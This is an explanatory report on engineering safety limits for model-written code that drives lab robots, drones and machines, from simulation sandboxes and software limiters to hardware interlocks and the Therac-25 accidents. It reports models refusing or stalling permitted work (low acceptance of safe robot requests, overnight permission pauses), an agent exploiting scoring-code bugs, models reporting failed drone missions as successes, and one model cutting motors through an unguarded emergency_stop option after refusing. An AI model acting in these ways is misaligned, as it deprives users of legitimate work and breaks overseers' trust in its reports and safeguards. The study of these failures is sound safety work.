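Having someone else write the test helps less if the model can read it. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with 16 simulated tasks whose scoring code didn't match the instructions. An agent that learned with access to the scoring code succeeded in 52% of test runs, compared with 28% for an agent that was told only whether each attempt had passed. When the researchers rescored the same runs with rules that matched the instructions, the first agent succeeded in 45% and the second in 47%, so the first agent's whole advantage came from learning the scoring code's mistakes.

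It makes sense for a person to set the physical rules, as Wang and colleagues did. It also makes sense for a person to write the pass criteria before the model writes the program, and to keep them where the model can't access them. Tests written by people have bugs too. An audit in the survey found 22 bugs in seven robot simulation benchmarks, including a checker that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Checking a test on runs that should fail, as Kim and colleagues did with their 542 faulty programs, is an easy way to find such bugs.

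### A simulated laboratory

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that models some of the physics of a laboratory with a liquid handler, an arm that carries plates, and machines that seal, peel, heat and read them. A language model turns a written procedure into one sequence of commands for all of this equipment. The sandbox is a three-dimensional copy of the laboratory with moving joints and solid surfaces. It uses the laboratory's usual control software, except for the modules that pass commands to each robot.

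A run stops if objects that shouldn't touch collide, if the arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, or if a position is out of reach. The model then gets a plain-English description of the problem and tries again.

Six models from 2025 wrote the commands for a PCR procedure, and only GPT-5's version worked the first time. The other five versions tried to put the plate into the heating machine and the plate reader without opening them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed both errors after one collision message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the error named in the message, so their code hit the other closed machine on the next run.

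Asking a model to review its own work was not a good substitute for the simulation. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan for two plates and asked it to look for mistakes without running anything. It noticed that both plates would end up in the plate reader and moved one, then noticed that this plate now blocked the transfer position and moved it again. It declared the result ready, but the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines, and one plate was turned the wrong way. This was only one trial, and the model is now over a year old, so newer models may well do better.

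Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shows the opposite problem, where a wrong sequence passes the simulation. Its third attempt satisfied every check but left out the command to peel the seal off the plate before reading it. Nothing collided, because a sealed plate still fits into the reader. A researcher spotted the missing step.

Hsu and colleagues say their simulation doesn't cover liquids, chemical reactions or biology. A pass shows that the robots can make the movements, but a person still has to judge whether the experiment makes sense. They also prioritized working movements over exact positions, so the sandbox is better at catching an arm that hits a closed lid than one that scrapes past it by a millimeter.

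One PCR procedure ran on the real robots from start to finish without help. The test wells gave a strong signal, the control wells stayed at the baseline, and the values were similar to those from the same procedure done by hand. This run shows that the approach can work, but one run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

### Does a pass carry over to the machine?

Few studies measure how often a program that passes in simulation also works on the machine, and the best figures come from robot arms. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESET*, had Claude Opus 5.5 improve robot programs by practicing in simulated scenes, each rebuilt from a recording of one successful demonstration. The finished programs then ran unchanged on four real robots:

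| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer (two arms) | 97% | 91% |
| Franka (two arms) | 96% | 95% |
| ARX LIFT2 (two arms on a lift) | 80% | 76% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 84% | 33% |

The humanoid shifts its body whenever its arms move. The simulation held its lower body still, so the programs never had to compensate.

Averages could be similar even if many individual runs disagreed, so Sun and colleagues also recreated real trials in simulation with the objects in the same places. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. A simulator that always predicted success would have matched 91% of the xTrainer trials and 76% of the LIFT2 trials, because those were the robots' real success rates. The LIFT2 result is therefore much stronger evidence that the simulation can predict individual outcomes.

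These simulations were carefully built, but even small errors in them can make the results very misleading. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues made the simulated table 2 cm too low. The first draft of a cup-stacking program happened to release the cup at the right height for that table and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the model found nothing to fix. When tested in the correct simulation, the resulting programs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% for programs practiced with the right table. Errors can also make good programs fail in simulation. In 12 of 18 tests with objects 10% to 20% too large, programs that worked in the correct simulation failed at least half the time.

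Many laboratories could use their method for finding such errors, which is to replay the recorded demonstration in the simulation. The demonstration worked on the real table, so if the simulated gripper closes on air, the simulation is wrong. Together with a comparison of the objects' outlines, this check flagged 13 of the 16 errors in size or table height that broke a program. It can't detect a wrong weight or friction, so they had the programs practice with several values. In a task where a mug was passed from one arm to the other, this practice raised the success rate with a mug three times too heavy from 10% to 100%.

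In other studies, simulated and real results match less closely. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the ten tasks that model-written programs solved in simulation also succeeded on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) mostly tests trained neural networks instead of written programs, and every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In matched runs, 57 succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot, and 10 did the reverse. One reason was that a plastic bin was much lighter in reality than in simulation, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, and the bin's weight is a typical one.

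*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating a success rate in simulation as an upper limit, but trusting it more for comparing controllers. That seems right for model-written code too. If version B of a script beats version A in the sandbox, B is probably the better one to try on the physical equipment, even if neither will do as well there.

Comparable figures for liquid handlers, microscopes and factory equipment don't seem to exist. A laboratory can collect its own by recording whether each script that passes in the sandbox then works on the machine. A useful estimate requires a fair number of scripts, because even if 20 in a row work, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

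## Software limits between the code and the machine

Some mistakes appear only during the real run. The line `pump.dispense(total / wells)` may send a sensible volume in one run and ten times as much in the next because someone typed the wrong total. A software limit checks the volume just before the command reaches the pump, and can refuse the command, trim the volume to a permitted value, or hold the command until the equipment is ready.

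A simple version is a function that stands between the script and the driver:

```python
def set_temperature(target):
    if not 4 <= target <= 80:
        raise ValueError(f"{target} °C is outside 4-80 °C")
    if not lid_closed():
        raise RuntimeError("close the lid before heating")
    heater.set_temperature(target)
```

The range test accepts only values inside the limits, so it also rejects "not a number", which the more obvious check `if target > 80` would let through.

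This function rejects out-of-range values instead of trimming them to the limit. If a script requested 95 °C to separate strands of DNA and the function silently sent 80 °C, the script would finish normally but the experiment would fail for no visible reason. Trimming works better for speeds, because an arm that moves more slowly than requested usually still reaches the right place.

A limit protects the equipment only if the script can't go around it. A model that finds the original driver in the same folder may well import it and call `heater.set_temperature(95)` directly. It is safer to put the limits in a separate program that has the only connection to the device. Some machines also have limits of their own. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, for example, the company's arms continuously calculate how much torque each joint may apply, to keep the force at the tool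 and the elbow below a set maximum. (Safety-rated stops are a separate layer.)

### Rules about doors, vials and arms

Range limits can't stop an arm from hitting a closed door, because every coordinate in the movement may be valid. The Hein Lab, a chemistry lab at the University of British Columbia, has a device that doses powders behind a software-controlled glass door. The door has broken because a programmer left out the command to open it.

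*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks commands sent to lab equipment. RABIT records the equipment's state, such as which doors are open and whether each arm is holding something, and passes on a command only if that state permits it. Afterward, it reads the devices again and compares their state with the one it expected. If the two differ, it stops the run and reports a malfunction.

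RABIT has 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule forbids an arm from entering a device whose door is closed, and another forbids closing the door while the arm is inside. A third caps values such as temperature and stirring speed. One of the lab's rules allows liquid to be added to a container only if it already holds a solid. The researchers took the rules from three months of recorded commands, from existing scripts and from the chemists. Where the recordings and the chemists disagreed, the researchers followed the chemists.

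A fault in the RABIT checker could let an arm hit something expensive, so RABIT was tested in three stages. The first used a simulator in which one arm moved among box-shaped models of the devices. The second used a testbed with two cheap arms and cardboard and toy equipment. RABIT ran in the real laboratory only after both of these stages.

For the main test, a colleague played a careless programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to scripts for the testbed. RABIT caught 8 at first and 12 after improvements, and the simulator caught one more.

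| Mistake | What RABIT did |
|---|---|
| The arm reaches into a device with its door closed | Stopped the run |
| The arm moves too low with an empty gripper | Stopped the run |
| The arm moves too low while holding a vial | Missed it until the researchers added the vial's size |
| One arm moves to where the other is waiting | Missed it, so new rules gave the arms separate turns or separate areas |
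| The arm never picks up the vial | Missed it, because the gripper had no sensor |
| The arm can't calculate a path and silently skips the move | Missed it, but the simulator caught the collision that could follow |

The two arms were hard to keep apart because they came from different makers and used different coordinate frames. Converting between the frames gave positions that were off by 3 cm on average. No rule could catch the missing vial, because nothing measured whether it was there. A gripper sensor would provide that information, and a camera like the one in AEGIS might too.

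After the improvements, RABIT caught all six mistakes that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would merely have wasted chemicals. It raised no false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating these results as a detection rate for real use. In addition, a person made these mistakes, and a model might make different ones.

RABIT's rule checks alone added about 0.03 seconds to each command. With the simulator, the delay was about 2 seconds, which more than doubled the time per command. Most of the delay came from the simulator's graphical display, so a version without the display should be much faster.

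RABIT stops the experiment when it detects a violation, but the researchers point out that stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while holding a vial of volatile liquid is in the way of the person who comes to see what went wrong. For some steps, it would be safer for the arm to put the vial down before stopping.

### Limits that a model can read

RABIT's users describe their equipment in configuration files for the checker. Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on August 27, 2026. The standard also gives such a description to the model. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a common driver with two basic kinds of command. A "read" command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command sets one.

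The driver stores plain-language notes about things the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write these notes themselves or answer questions from an AI agent that writes them. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the model may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

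So the limits depend on what the user thinks to mention. If the user of the laser set-up described only the power supply, the driver's limits would again be far too wide for the diode. It makes sense for a person to read the generated file with the whole set-up in mind, especially if an agent wrote the notes.

A model can send commands to equipment one at a time or combine them into a script. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and wrote a script that aligned the laser without further help. Scripts are useful for jobs that are too long or too fast for a model to supervise. Any limit therefore has to apply to the script as well as to the commands the model sends directly.

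The most direct test of the safety checks comes from Carnegie Mellon University. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an IT company's analysis of the release, researchers there created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that didn't respond
- an emergency stop that was already active

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. This is the right kind of test, but it is small. Even if the six were a random sample of possible faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

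Two other pilots show problems that such limits don't solve. In one, at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude adjusted how fast a robot pipetted a protein solution. When bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Each retry was presumably within the limits. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run.

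QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had Claude write a script to bring a laser back to its exact frequency after a disturbance. The finished script ran without a model and succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, whereas a script that four people had spent months on worked 58% of the time. But during development Claude often paused to ask permission for slightly risky steps, which left some experiments idle all night. It also couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

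The partners wrote these accounts themselves. When noze looked on August 29, no specification, test suite or written security model was public, so outsiders couldn't check how the driver enforces its limits. Anthropic planned to make the standard open source after the preview. Older standards, such as SiLA 2 from 2018, already let laboratory instruments exchange commands. The new standard adds a description written for a model to read, which includes the limits.

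### A fence around a drone

Limits are easier to test on a drone, because anyone can see whether it left the permitted area. Ramos Silva and Burke gave eleven models ready-made drone commands, which go through a program called DroneServer that treats the model as untrusted. Before passing on a command, the server checks who sent it, whether it is within the limits on height and speed, and whether the drone is in a suitable state. It also checks the destination against a geofence, a boundary on the map that the drone must not cross. If the checking code fails, the server blocks the command. The checks take about 0.12 milliseconds.

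The drone's autopilot can have its own geofence, but someone may have switched it off, so the server keeps a separate one. When position data is old or missing, the server still accepts commands to land, hold or return, but refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere new.

In 110 simulated trials, the researchers told a model to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, far outside the fence. The model declined in 48 of them. In the other 62 it sent the command and the server blocked it, so no drone left the permitted area. These trials show that the models' refusals weren't needed to keep the drones inside the fence. They are weaker evidence that the fence is accurate, because a boundary drawn 100 meters too far out would also have blocked a 50 km flight.

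Tests on real quadcopters took place in netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. On one flight, the server rejected a target 30 meters outside the fence, and the drone held its position and landed normally. Of the 27 real flight trials, 25 succeeded. The model aborted the other two, one after the server had rejected a target.

DroneServer requires confirmation for its most dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors. It replies with a description of the consequence and a one-time code, and the model has to send the command again with that code. This stops accidental commands, but in simulated tests with a deliberately malicious prompt, some models returned the code and cut the motors. The limits on height, speed and position cannot be overridden this way.

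### Reports that mislead the model

A mission can fail even when all these checks pass. Ramos Silva and Burke had nine models each supervise one long simulated survey with 16 waypoints, and six of the nine trials failed. When the server tracked the mission and a simple script started it, a drone completed a 37.8-minute survey even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. That survey followed a different route, so the comparison isn't exact. But the drone also finished a repeat of the benchmark's own long mission after the researchers killed the controlling program partway through.

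The researchers blame how the work was divided. Only the model had a record of the whole mission, including where it began and what counted as finished. The server handled one leg at a time, but some of its messages, such as "mission complete", described the whole mission and gave the model little reason to keep going.

The same problem caused many failures on shorter missions:

- In 20 trials, the model gave its next command before the drone had arrived. The flight command had returned "success", which meant only that the drone had accepted it. The command's description did tell models to check for arrival.
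- In 16 trials, a fault in the server left parts of the route unflown. In 10 of these, the server reported the mission as complete and the model passed that on to the operator.

In the study, 123 of 1,037 trials failed, and the models reported 62 of those failures as successes. In 30 of the 62, the model was repeating a message from the server, which makes them easier to excuse than the other 32. One model said the mission was complete and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 meters from where the drone should have been. No model claimed success in the 18 failures with an obvious error.

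A command's name can also mislead. `hold_position` takes effect instantly, but some models treated it as a command to wait. They reported holding for about 10 seconds when the server's clock showed 2.6 to 5.1 seconds.

The remedy is to make each reply describe what the server has measured, which removes one cause of failure and makes the others easier to see. "Accepted, 58 meters to go" is much harder to misread than "success". Ramos Silva and Burke also plan to add a real wait command and a timestamp for every reading. Their corrected server no longer reported missions as flown when they hadn't been, but some models still failed the same task, leaving the drone hovering above its launch point.

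### Slowing down before the limit

A fence or a range limit either allows a command or blocks it, which works badly for a quantity such as temperature that can keep changing after the command stops. If a heater runs at full power until the plate reaches its limit of 80 °C, the heat still in the element will push the plate past it. A control barrier function avoids this by allowing less heating as the plate gets closer to the limit.

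The method starts with a number, *h*, that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. For a heater with an 80 °C limit, *h* can be the remaining margin, 80 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature. The rule is that the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to its size:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.1 × *h*

Here 0.1 per second is a setting that the engineer chooses. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so the rule becomes:

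heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (80 − *T*)

At 75 °C, the plate may warm by at most 0.5 °C per second, and at 79 °C by at most 0.1 °C per second. Even if it always heats as fast as the rule allows, its margin below the 80 °C limit shrinks by the same proportion each second. A 5 °C margin falls to 1.8 °C after ten seconds and 0.5 °C after 23, and it never reaches zero.

The filter controls power, not temperature, so it needs a model of the plate. Suppose it takes 500 joules to warm the plate by 1 °C, and the plate loses 1 watt for every degree it is above a 22 °C room. The filter can then permit enough power to replace the lost heat, plus 500 watts for each degree per second of allowed heating:

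| Temperature | Fastest heating allowed | Most power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 2 °C per second | 1,038 watts |
| 75 °C | 0.5 °C per second | 303 watts |
| 79 °C | 0.1 °C per second | 107 watts |
| 80 °C | None | 58 watts |

With a 300-watt heater, the filter leaves commands unchanged until the temperature is just above 75 °C. At 79 °C, it reduces a 300-watt command to 107 watts but lets a 40-watt command through unchanged. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety design for automated laboratories, extends this to several limits at once. Among the commands that satisfy every limit, its filter finds the one closest to the original command.

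The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and the same heater shows what happens when each one fails.

**The model has to be correct.** If a lid halves the plate's heat loss, the filter will permit slightly too much power and the plate will settle at about 80.6 °C. That may be tolerable, and setting the limit at 78 °C would allow for the error. The model also leaves out the heat stored in the element, which matters more in a heavy hot plate.

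The filter depends on an accurate temperature sensor. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, the plate can reach about 83 °C. If the sensor slips off the plate and reads 22 °C, the filter will never reduce the power.

A software limit works only if the heater can keep the plate safe, which engineers call having enough actuator authority. Suppose a reaction on the plate releases 100 watts of heat. At 80 °C, the plate loses only 58 watts, so it keeps warming even with the heater off. If the reaction lasted long enough, the plate would reach 122 °C. Only active cooling or stopping the reaction would help.

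The filter also has to run often enough. If it allowed 0.5 °C per second at 75 °C and didn't check again for 20 seconds, the plate could reach 85 °C. The models in the drone study typically took 0.6 to 3 seconds to choose each step, and a robot arm needs corrections far faster than that. The filter therefore belongs in the device's firmware or in a small program running alongside it.

Many laboratory commands, such as moving a plate, are single steps and can't be adjusted continuously in this way. For these, *Safe-SDL* borrows an idea from databases. The system reserves the devices, simulates the step, checks the simulated result against the limits, and only then carries out the step and confirms it. If anything fails, the system cancels the step and rolls it back. Rolling back can't unmix two liquids the way it restores a database's old records, so most of the benefit comes from the checks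 before the step.

### Turning written rules into checks

Most laboratories already have safety rules, but they are written as sentences in a manual. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a small language model to translate such sentences into checks that run during an experiment. The model extracts the substances, the relevant actions and the condition to test from each rule. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient in bleach), the actions are pour, transfer and mix, and the resulting check stops a robot from pouring one substance into a container that holds the other. Ordinary code runs the finished checks, so no language model has to make a decision during the experiment.

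Getting the condition right was the hardest part. The model reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time on rules from sources it hadn't trained on. This score slightly understates its accuracy, because the same condition worded differently may not count as a match. The model was much better at recognizing which actions a rule applied to, and that alone often triggered the right check.

Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated runs with LabGuard's checks, and 6.2% of its interventions were unnecessary by the study's measure. The paper compares the 23.8% with 39.5%, which is the rate with checks written by the same model before training, not the rate with no checks.

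Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 unsafe situations and 30 safe ones:

| How the rules became checks | Unsafe situations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 34 of 70 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 of 70 | 7 |
| Correct translations supplied by people | 54 of 70 | 4 |

Better translation would therefore have caught 13 more. The remaining 16 needed checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as monitoring the heat from a reaction. All of this took place in simulation, where the contents of every container were known exactly. A real laboratory would have to track the contents itself, and a mislabeled bottle would defeat the check.

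For now, LabGuard seems most useful for writing a first draft of the rules. Someone who knows the laboratory can review a few dozen translated rules in an afternoon, which is quicker than writing them from scratch.

### When the limit is wrong

People and models make the same kinds of mistakes when writing limits as when writing other code. A chemist took about three hours to describe the Hein Lab's equipment for RABIT, and the researchers then spent about four hours fixing errors. One error was a minus sign instead of a plus in a position, which would have made RABIT protect the wrong spot.

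DroneServer had a unit error in a safety rule. The server was supposed to bring the drone home when its battery fell to 25%, written in the code as 0.25. But one autopilot reported a 77% charge as 77.0, not 0.77, so with that autopilot the rule would not have triggered until the battery was practically empty. Ramos Silva and Burke corrected the error and added a test for both scales. They also found that their own code had five times turned "20 meters above home" into an order to fly underground, because it mixed up ways of measuring height.

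A limit can also cover one route to an action and miss another. DroneServer required confirmation before `kill_motors` but not before the "kill" option of `emergency_stop`, which does the same thing. In a simulated test, GPT-5.2 refused a malicious order to cut the motors but then called `emergency_stop` with that option. The researchers have since fixed this.

None of these errors shows up in normal operation, because a limit that never triggers looks the same as one that hasn't been needed. Testers can find them by breaking every rule once on purpose, in simulation or on cheap equipment, as Wattoo and colleagues did. For the battery rule, that means simulating a battery that runs down and checking whether the drone turns back.

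### Needless refusals

Limits that are too strict also cause trouble. If a checker wrongly refuses one command in a thousand, a job with 500 commands has a 39% chance of stopping unnecessarily. People soon look for ways around such a checker. The RABIT researchers visited another laboratory that had stopped using its safety sensors because they might malfunction or raise false alarms.

Language models tend to be too strict when they judge safety on their own. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested this with 230 written requests to robots. Their system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list the possible hazards of a request, then applies fixed rules to accept it, refuse it or ask a person for more information. If SafeGate accepts the request, it sets conditions for the run, such as a minimum distance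 from people, and stops the robot if any condition is broken.

| System | Safe requests accepted | Unsafe requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12% | 0% |
| SELP, based on written constraints | 86% | 26% |
| RoboGuard, based on written constraints | 75% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for clarification on nearly 80% of the safe requests. Both models are old, and newer ones may well be less overcautious. The more lasting result is that GPT-4o did much better when it only listed hazards and fixed rules made the decision. However, on ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask for clarification, SafeGate asked only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

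A refusal does less harm if it comes with a reason. DroneServer's refusals include the rule that applied and a suggested fix. On its ordinary missions, models completed 85 of the 141 trials in which at least one command had failed or been refused.

### Safe commands that are unsafe together

Most limits check one command at a time. Suppose a pump may dispense up to 100 microliters per command, and a script sends 50 microliters to the same well eight times. Every command passes, but the total is 400 microliters, which is more than the well can hold. To catch this, the limiter has to keep a running total for each well.

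In a drone simulation, one model flew a drone to a hospital, drew a new geofence around the hospital and switched the fence on. The flight and the new fence were both allowed, but the launch point was now outside the boundary, so the server refused every command that would have brought the drone home.

Obi and colleagues included ten simulated tasks in which no single object or action was dangerous but the combination was. SafeGate blocked all ten, along with 20 tasks that were hazardous for other reasons. But the set contained no safe tasks, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

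Writing a rule for every dangerous combination soon becomes impractical. A laboratory with 12 devices has 66 possible pairs, and groups of three and the order of commands add many more cases. It is easier to list the states that must never occur, such as an overfull well or a drone that can't get home, and check before each command whether it would lead to one. The limiter can then catch an unforeseen combination if it would end in a listed state.

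## Hardware interlocks and emergency stops

A software limit does nothing if the computer running it freezes or the script reaches the device by another route. Hardware interlocks still work in these cases because they respond directly to a physical change, such as an opening door or a rising temperature, and don't depend on the program.

| Device | How it works | A mistake it can stop |
|---|---|---|
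| Door switch in the power circuit | Opening the door separates contacts and breaks the circuit | A script starts a spindle with the door open |
| Thermal cut-out | A metal strip bends or a fuse melts at a fixed temperature and disconnects the heater | A setpoint of 600 °C instead of 60 |
| Pressure relief valve | The pressure pushes a spring-loaded plug off its seat | A pump keeps filling a closed vessel |
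| Limit switch | The moving part presses a switch near the end of its travel | A move in inches instead of millimeters |
| Safety relay | Two copies of a switch's signal hold the power on, and losing either one cuts it | A start command while a guard is open |
| Safety-rated controller | Duplicate processors run a separate safety program and check each other | An arm moves toward an area where a scanner has detected a person |
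| Emergency stop | A person presses a button, which stays down until someone releases it | Anything the person notices in time |

The relief valve is the simplest of these devices. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. At 6 bar, the pressure on an opening 10 mm across exerts about 47 newtons, so a spring set to that force lets the valve open at 6 bar. This works regardless of what the code does, because software can't change the spring.

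A device's name doesn't always show whether it works independently of software. On many 3D printers, the limit switches only send a signal to the firmware, which controls whether the motor stops. Finding out whether a machine's switches depend on firmware requires tracing their wiring.

### From an open door to a motor without power

Suppose a script has a milling machine's spindle turning at 8,000 rpm when someone opens the enclosure door. In a typical circuit, this happens:

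1. The door pulls a metal key out of the switch, which forces two pairs of contacts apart.
2. Each pair was passing 24 volts to a safety relay, and both signals now disappear.
3. The relay cuts the current to two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply.
4. Springs open both contactors, and the motor loses power.
5. A brake that needs power to stay open closes on the shaft.

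The first four steps usually take less than a tenth of a second. The script may still be sending commands to the spindle, but they have no effect.

Most faults in this circuit also stop the machine. A broken wire has the same effect as an open door. If one contactor's contacts weld together, the other still cuts the power. An extra contact on each contactor signals the weld to the relay, which then blocks a restart. Without that check, the first weld could go unnoticed until a second weld removed the protection.

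A heavy spindle can keep turning for several seconds after it loses power. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), therefore requires a lock as well as a switch if someone could reach a dangerous part before it stops. The lock keeps the door closed until the danger has passed.

When power returns after the door interlock has cut it, a "run" output that the program left on could restart the spindle, as it could after a power cut. The controller should therefore receive a copy of the door signal and cancel the run command when the door opens.

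### What happened when software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat shallow tumors with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays produced from those electrons. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL relied more on software for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware.

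Eleven Therac-25s went into use. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of the patients died.

Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, because of a timing error. In the second, the operator selected X-rays by mistake, changed the entry to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within 8 seconds. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for edits only during the first part of that time. The equipment in the beam's path moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

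AECL later measured about 25,000 rads under these conditions, more than a hundred times a normal treatment dose. The radiation overloaded the machine's sensors, which indicated a low dose. The error appeared only when someone edited quickly, so practiced operators were more likely to trigger it, and AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it at first.

The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. At a training center at the University of Chicago, new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week. No patient was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. The two machines differed in more than these circuits, but few accident histories offer a comparison this close to a controlled one.

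The Chicago case also shows how an interlock can hide a bug. The fuses had been blowing ever since the center got the machine, but the center's physicist found the reason only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler. If a model-written script trips an interlock, somebody should find out why before resetting the interlock.

AECL's first remedy was to have users remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. Then, in January 1987, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded a hardware interlock to confirm the equipment's position in the beam. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. An FDA official wrote that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the added safety features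 would prevent another catastrophe.

Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents to several factors, including software bugs, missing hardware interlocks, AECL's software engineering, and its slow response to reports from hospitals. One of their lessons is "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control". Decades later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them, which brings back the problem they were supposed to solve.

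### How engineers rate reliability

Interlocks fail too, so engineers rate each one's reliability. For machinery, they mostly use the performance levels of ISO 13849, which run from *a* to *e*. IEC 61508, a more general standard, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Both standards can express reliability as the chance per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the interlock unable to work when needed.

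| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures | Nearest integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 330,000 to 1 million hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | Over 10 million hours | SIL 3 |

Safety integrity level (SIL) 4 is for hazards beyond those of ordinary machines. IEC 61508 rates protection that rarely has to act by its chance of failing each time it is needed. At SIL 2, that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

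A million hours is 114 years, but a thousand machines running around the clock add up to 8.8 million hours a year. At level d, between one and nine of those machines would lose their protection each year. A failed door switch hurts someone only if they open the door at the wrong moment and nothing else stops the machine, so injuries would be rarer than failures.

The required level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. If a machine could cause a permanent injury and people are often near it, ISO 13849 leads to level d if they could probably avoid the danger and level e if they couldn't.

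These figures describe random failures of parts, such as worn contacts. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards instead specify how to write, review and test it. Testing alone can't demonstrate such low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a team would need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on one machine. AECL said it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, which turned out to mean hours of use. Even with no failures, that would only rule out rates above about one in 900 hours.

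A precise risk estimate can be meaningless. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but it excluded programming errors and gave no justification for the figure.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, has three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
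| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | A heater, or a motor with a strong brake |
| 1 | The drive slows the machine under power, and then the power goes off | A heavy spindle that would otherwise coast |
| 2 | The drive stops the machine and keeps the power on | An arm holding a part between two steps |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. It must also be a backup for other safeguards, not a substitute. One reason is that someone might take a second to notice a problem and hit the button, and in that time a UR5 arm at its default speed can move more than 80 cm.

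A `robot.stop()` command or a stop button on a laptop screen depends on the same computer, cable and driver as the script that has gone wrong, so neither is an emergency stop in this sense.

### How far away is far enough?

Instead of a door, some machines have a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when a person breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough from the machine that the machine stops before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, last revised in 2024, gives the method for calculating this distance. The first step is to multiply the person's approach speed by the total stopping time.

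Say the curtain takes 0.03 seconds to respond, the relay and contactors take 0.07, and the arm takes 0.4 to come to rest, for a total of 0.5 seconds. The standard's walking speed is 1,600 mm per second:

1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm

The distance must also allow for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before it reacts. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, the usual allowance is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm, which raises the distance from 800 mm to 928 mm. For hands close to the machine, the standard uses a faster speed of 2,000 mm per second.

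A camera monitored by a language model is too slow to protect people. AEGIS took about 13 seconds to halt its robot, and by the same calculation, a person can walk almost 21 meters in that time.

A new script can also make the curtain's existing distance too short. If a model raises the arm's speed and the total stopping time grows from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the required distance becomes 1,248 mm and the curtain is 320 mm too close. Nothing in the script refers to the curtain, so a reviewer could easily miss the connection. The installer should measure the stopping time with the heaviest load at the highest speed the arm can reach, or cap the speed with a safety-rated function.

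### Rules for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings.

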